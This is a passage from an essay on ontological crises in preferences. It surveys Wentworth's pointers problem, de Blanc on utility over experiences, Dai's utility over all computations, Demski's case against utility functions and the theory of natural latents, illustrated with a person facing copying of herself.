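John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, made this difficulty central to *The Pointers Problem* (2020). A *latent variable* is something that a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly. Trees and other people's happiness are latent variables, because we sense only light, sound and so on, and infer the rest. Wentworth argues that human values are mostly about latent variables. We also want these variables to actually have certain values, whatever we estimate them to be. Someone may hope that a man who went missing ten years ago is living happily, although she will never find out.

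A latent variable belongs to a model, and the model may be wrong. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. She wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. But if there are no ghosts, no arrangement of matter would make them happy. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in someone's model, and what "correspond" means.

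Someone who wants to help a person get what she wants must choose which model of the world to use. Her own model will lead to bad predictions wherever it is wrong, but a better one may not contain the things she cares about. Asking her to judge the results doesn't avoid this problem. Wentworth imagines someone who ranks possible worlds by looking at pictures of them. She ranks a world with a genocide in a distant country as highly as one without it, because the genocide doesn't appear in the pictures. She ranks another world low because she sees mass graves on the news there. An observer who relied on her rankings might wrongly conclude that she minds genocide only when it is reported.

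Wentworth thinks the problem can be solved in some cases. Trees share a pattern, and examining one helps to predict what others will be like. Even an alien with a very different model could notice this. The concept of a ghost probably has no such pattern behind it.

If a desire turns out to have no referent, how much that matters depends on what else the person cares about. Suppose Anna practises partly to please her grandmother's ghost. If she stops believing in ghosts, she might give up the wish, or decide that she was honouring her grandmother's memory all along. If the ghost was her main reason for playing music or keeping her promises, she may not know how to revise her wishes, and may not trust her first reaction. "My future self" seems to fall between "trees", which has a referent, and "ghosts", which has none. Both of Anna's successors will be real people with most of what she expected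 her future self to have, but she expected only one.

### Physical histories and experiences

One might hope to avoid translating desires into each new description of the world by choosing a better domain of preference from the start. That domain should remain usable when physical theories change, allow preferences about "me" and "now", and fit what people want.

Histories of the universe, as our best physics describes them, are the obvious candidates for the objects of preference, because they include the past and distant strangers. Indexical preferences can be expressed by marking an individual and a time in a history. But the descriptions change whenever physics does, so a utility function defined over them is the kind that leads to ontological crises. Defining the function also requires identifying everything people care about among the particles or fields, and marking an individual requires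 deciding which particles make up a person.

Defining a utility function over experiences avoids some of these difficulties. As de Blanc notes, an agent's possible sequences of sensations stay the same when it adopts a new theory, and the reward-maximising AIXI relies on this. Such a utility function is already first-personal, though Anna would still have to ask *whose* experiences count once there are two of her. It also cannot express a preference between two positions that feel the same throughout.

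Some people think that a person's utility function can depend only on her own experiences. De Blanc sets out their argument in *The Domain of Your Utility Function* (2009). The outside world can influence a person's decisions only through her mind, so when she chooses between outcomes, she can only be choosing between experiences she expects to have. If she says she would die to save others, they reply that she must expect enormous satisfaction in her last moments.

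De Blanc finds it psychologically unrealistic that a few moments could contain enough satisfaction to outweigh the rest of a life. His main objection is that the argument confuses the act of imagining a future with the future being imagined. When Anna considers a plan, she imagines the futures it could lead to. She does this in her present mind, but what she imagines may include her friends, strangers and events after her death as well as her own future mind. She can base her evaluation on any of it.

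A commenter on the post tested the argument with a thought experiment about two pills. Your best friend is dying. If he takes pill A, he will recover, but you will believe for the rest of your life that he died. If you take pill B, he will die, but you will believe that he is well and living far away, and will sometimes have pleasant hallucinated conversations with him. Most people would presumably choose pill A, even though it gives them worse experiences.

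Another commenter replied that agents have only sense data to go on, so any utility function they can apply must take sense data as input, even if it first reconstructs the state of the world from them. The reply has some merit. We could take a person's whole sequence of experiences, including what she read on the packet before choosing a pill, and assign it a high value if it makes her friend's recovery likely. Her choices would then fit a utility function over experiences.

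But this function values her experiences only as evidence about her friend. If she learned that the packets had the wrong labels, the same experiences would be evidence of his death, and their value would have to change. New physics could have the same effect by changing what her observations are evidence of. So a utility function defined only over experiences can reproduce ordinary concern for others, but it then loses the stability that made it attractive.

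### The histories of all computations

Dai suggested a much larger domain when he introduced updateless decision theory. Number all possible computer programs P1, P2, P3 and so on. Let E1 be the complete record of what happens when P1 runs, E2 the record for P2, and so on. Some of the programs simulate universes, with many different physical laws. A utility function then assigns a number to the whole list:

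u(E1, E2, E3, …)

If physicists replace their theory, Anna learns that she lives in a different program from the one she expected, but she still ranks the same lists. A critic told Dai that this couldn't work because nobody will ever know the true laws of the universe for certain. Dai replied that if reality consists of all possible programs, we already know the laws of the whole and are only uncertain about which programs we are in.

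This approach still works after any change in physics that a program could simulate, though, as Dai acknowledged, it leaves out uncomputable universes. The problem of translation also remains. To say that she wants her future self to be comfortable, Anna would need a way to recognise future selves and comfort in the record of every program in which they might occur, which would require solving every possible ontological crisis in advance.

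Indexical preferences are also a problem. The list doesn't mark any individual, so Anna can't use it to favour whichever copy she turns out to be. Dai's own concern was that the domain could represent almost any conceivable preference, and so seemed useless for working out how to combine different people's preferences.

### Demski's case against utility functions over worlds

Abram Demski, another researcher on the theory of agents, goes in the opposite direction in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). Instead of looking for a domain large enough to contain every possible reality, he starts from whatever the agent can think about. He presents this as an alternative to a view that he calls *reductive utility*, which makes three claims:

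- An agent's beliefs are about possible physical configurations of the universe, perhaps with indexical facts added.
- Its preferences are a utility function that assigns a number to each configuration.
- The utility function is *computable*, meaning that some program can read the description of a world, print its utility to any accuracy requested, and stop.

The first two claims appeal to anyone who thinks that physical facts settle all the others. They imply that if an agent cares about beauty or consciousness, its utility function must be able to identify them from a description of quarks. They also imply that nobody who knew all the physical facts about a world could be unsure how good it was. The third claim seems natural because an agent has to use its utility function, and it is unclear how it could use one that it can't calculate.

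In Demski's counterexample, you can press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whichever day you choose, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write a history as a string of digits, with 1 for the day you press the button and 0 for every other day. A program can read the string until it finds a 1 and then print 10. If the string contains only zeros, the program keeps reading forever.

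No other program can do better. If a program printed −10 for the string of zeros, it must have stopped after reading some finite number of digits, say a thousand. It would then also print −10 for a history in which you press the button on day 1,001, because the first thousand digits are the same. A computable utility function therefore cannot depend this much on what happens after every finite point.

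People may have preferences like this. Someone who hopes that humanity will never die out cares about a fact that no finite part of history can establish. Defenders of reductive utility could welcome the result, because such preferences cause problems. In another version of the button example, pressing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n, and never pressing it is still worth −10. Waiting from day 1 to day 2 raises the value from 9 to 9.5, and waiting until day 10 raises it to 9.9. No day is best, because waiting one more day is always better, but someone who always waits never presses the button and gets −10.

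Demski wants a theory that allows such preferences, and finds one in Jeffrey's framework with Bolker's axioms. Defenders of reductive utility start with the utilities of complete worlds and use them to calculate the expected utility of everything else. Jeffrey's theory assigns utilities directly to propositions, so it doesn't need complete worlds. Chairs and quarks then have equal standing, as things whose existence the agent infers from its experience. Demski finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, but much easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions.

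Such an agent needs only a probability that it will ever press the button, which it can revise from day to day. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.4 to pressing the button on the first day, 0.2 to the second, 0.1 to the third and so on. These add up to a 0.8 chance that it will press the button at some point, which leaves a 0.2 chance that it never will.

| Days without pressing | Chance that you will ever press | Expected utility |
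|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 3.3 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.33 | −3.3 |

You can calculate each figure in one line of arithmetic, although no program can compute the utility of every complete history. In Demski's original version, you would press the button at once, because that is worth 10 and waiting gains you nothing.

Demski's preferred theory goes further and uses *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It allows an agent to revise its estimates in any way that doesn't let a reasonably efficient gambler win unlimited amounts from it. He would apply the same standard to estimates of value, so the agent would need no utility function. He admits that if waiting had a real benefit, such an agent might put off pressing the button for ever while always believing that it would eventually press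 it. We might well object to this behaviour even though the agent's beliefs would be coherent.

A reviewer of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* agreed that ontological crises are a real problem, but thought that Jeffrey's framework offers at most a hint of a solution. Demski doesn't specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions, or explain how its observations should change their desirability. The reviewer also argued that the problem can be solved without giving up utility functions. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory that replaces ordinary expected values with a more cautious kind, does this but restricts the preferences an agent can have. A simpler option might be to define the utility function over states of the everyday model and have the agent treat physics as a more detailed account of how those states change. Dai thinks people already do something similar.

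On the button example, the reviewer doubted that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and showed that Jeffrey's framework doesn't always make them manageable. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and the button is pressed on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. We can calculate the probability of a press on any given day. But the probability p that the button is ever pressed is a version of Chaitin's constant, which no program can calculate to arbitrary precision. The expected utility is 10p − 10(1 − p), or 20p − 10, so no program can calculate that either.

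Another reader objected that the example depends on a bad choice of worlds. With only two worlds, one in which you press the button and one in which you don't, the utility function is trivial to compute. Demski answered that an agent observes only whether it has pressed the button *so far*, so its model has to contain the separate days. He later conceded that he had combined several points in one contrast, and that one could accept utility functions over physical worlds without requiring them to be computable.

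The argument about the button therefore does little to show that preferences range over propositions, but the argument about ontology is more persuasive. When Anna learns quantum physics, she adds propositions about fields to her ranking, and "I finish the sonata" can keep its place. She needs opinions only about things she has considered. Since Demski starts from the agent's standpoint, these propositions can include thoughts about "me" and "now", provided that they are true or false at positions in a world. But keeping the words doesn't guarantee that they still refer to one thing. "My future self is comfortable" remains in Anna's ranking after she learns about the copying machine, but she doesn't know whether giving each successor £60 makes it more true than giving one of them £100.

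| Domain of preference | Under new physics | "Me" and "now" | Fit with what people want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Histories under our physics | needs translating | needs a marked individual and time | includes the past and other people, if one can find them in the physics |
| Experiences | stays the same | only differences that someone can experience | omits whether the friend recovers |
| Histories of all computations | stays the same if the physics is computable | has no marked individual | very general, but requires a way to find people in every program |
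| Propositions | stays open to new ones | can include thoughts about "me" and "now" | suits people with limited opinions, but old words may become ambiguous |

### Whether there has to be one right translation

Dai worried that ontological crises might have no solution. Many people dislike arbitrariness in ethics, so they would accept a translation of their values only if it followed from some principle. Evolution put our everyday models together piecemeal, and perhaps no principle fits them well enough. He thought nihilism might then be a reasonable response. A commenter on *Ontological Crisis in Humans* thought the problem was instead that too many translations are acceptable. Requiring that the robot still collect change in the house it was built for leaves many of them open. On this view, there is no solution only if one insists on a single right translation.

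For some concepts, a translation is unique in every way that matters. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two people who make the same predictions about two observable things, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latent variables. They ask when the first person can be sure that her variable is a function of the second person's, whatever the second person's turns out to be. Her variable has to meet two conditions:

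- *Mediation*: once one knows the variable, X₁ provides no further information about X₂.
- *Redundancy*: one can work out the variable from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two widely separated parts of a gas in equilibrium, one can work out the gas's temperature from either. Once one knows the temperature, neither state gives any further information about the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with these two properties a *natural latent*.

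The second person's variable must also satisfy mediation, so it carries all the information that X₁ and X₂ share. By redundancy, that shared information includes everything in the first person's variable, so the second person's variable must determine the first's. No condition weaker than redundancy would guarantee this, because the second person might use X₁ or X₂ as her variable, and the first person's variable must be determined by either one alone. Two natural latents for the same observations therefore determine each other, and differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do. If the conditions hold approximately, so does the result.

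Both conditions matter. Suppose someone tosses a biased coin in two batches of a thousand. The coin's bias satisfies mediation, but either batch gives only an estimate of it. The side that comes up more often is nearly always the same in both batches, but it doesn't satisfy mediation, because the exact number of heads in one batch still helps predict the number in the other.

This result should reassure de Blanc's agent that wanted to keep a region at a certain temperature. If the quantum model makes the same predictions as the old model about separate parts of the gas, and its variables account for how those parts are connected, then those variables will determine the temperature, even if the model doesn't include atoms.

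The referent of "my future self" is less secure. At present, Anna's body, memories and signature all lead to the same woman, which is something like redundancy. After the copying, her memories lead to two women and her original body to one. Wentworth and Lorell point out that natural latents don't always exist, and their theorem gives no guarantee when they don't.

It isn't clear how many of the things people value are natural latents. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises work on the subject for repeatedly using gases, dogs and trees as examples and rarely discussing friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It proposes test cases ranging from a particular ball called Bluey to monogamy and consciousness. One reader doubted that even chairs would pass, because what unites them is their use as seats for one person. Another argued that "honesty" already contains the judgement that the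 behaviour is good. If so, two people could make the same predictions about what someone will say and still disagree about whether she is honest.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that no single utility function could capture an organism's values, because the mechanisms by which organisms distinguish good from bad evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different contexts. This is a good reason to expect an accurate description of human values to be long and untidy. It doesn't rule out a utility function, since a ranking can be complete and transitive however complicated its origin. But if the mechanisms conflict and context determines which one prevails, a person may have no single ranking to translate, in either the old model of the world or the new one.

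A translation can be useful without being unique, because reasonable translations often agree about the choice at hand. Suppose Anna could have £100 paid to each of her two successors instead of only to the one with her original body. Paying both is better if she adds up or averages what her successors receive, and the options are equally good on the other readings, so she can choose without knowing what "my future self" means. When the alternatives are £60 for each and £100 for the one with her original body, the readings conflict. Anna can ask which reading she would be content to live by, but her earlier wish doesn't settle this, because she had never considered having two successors when she formed it.
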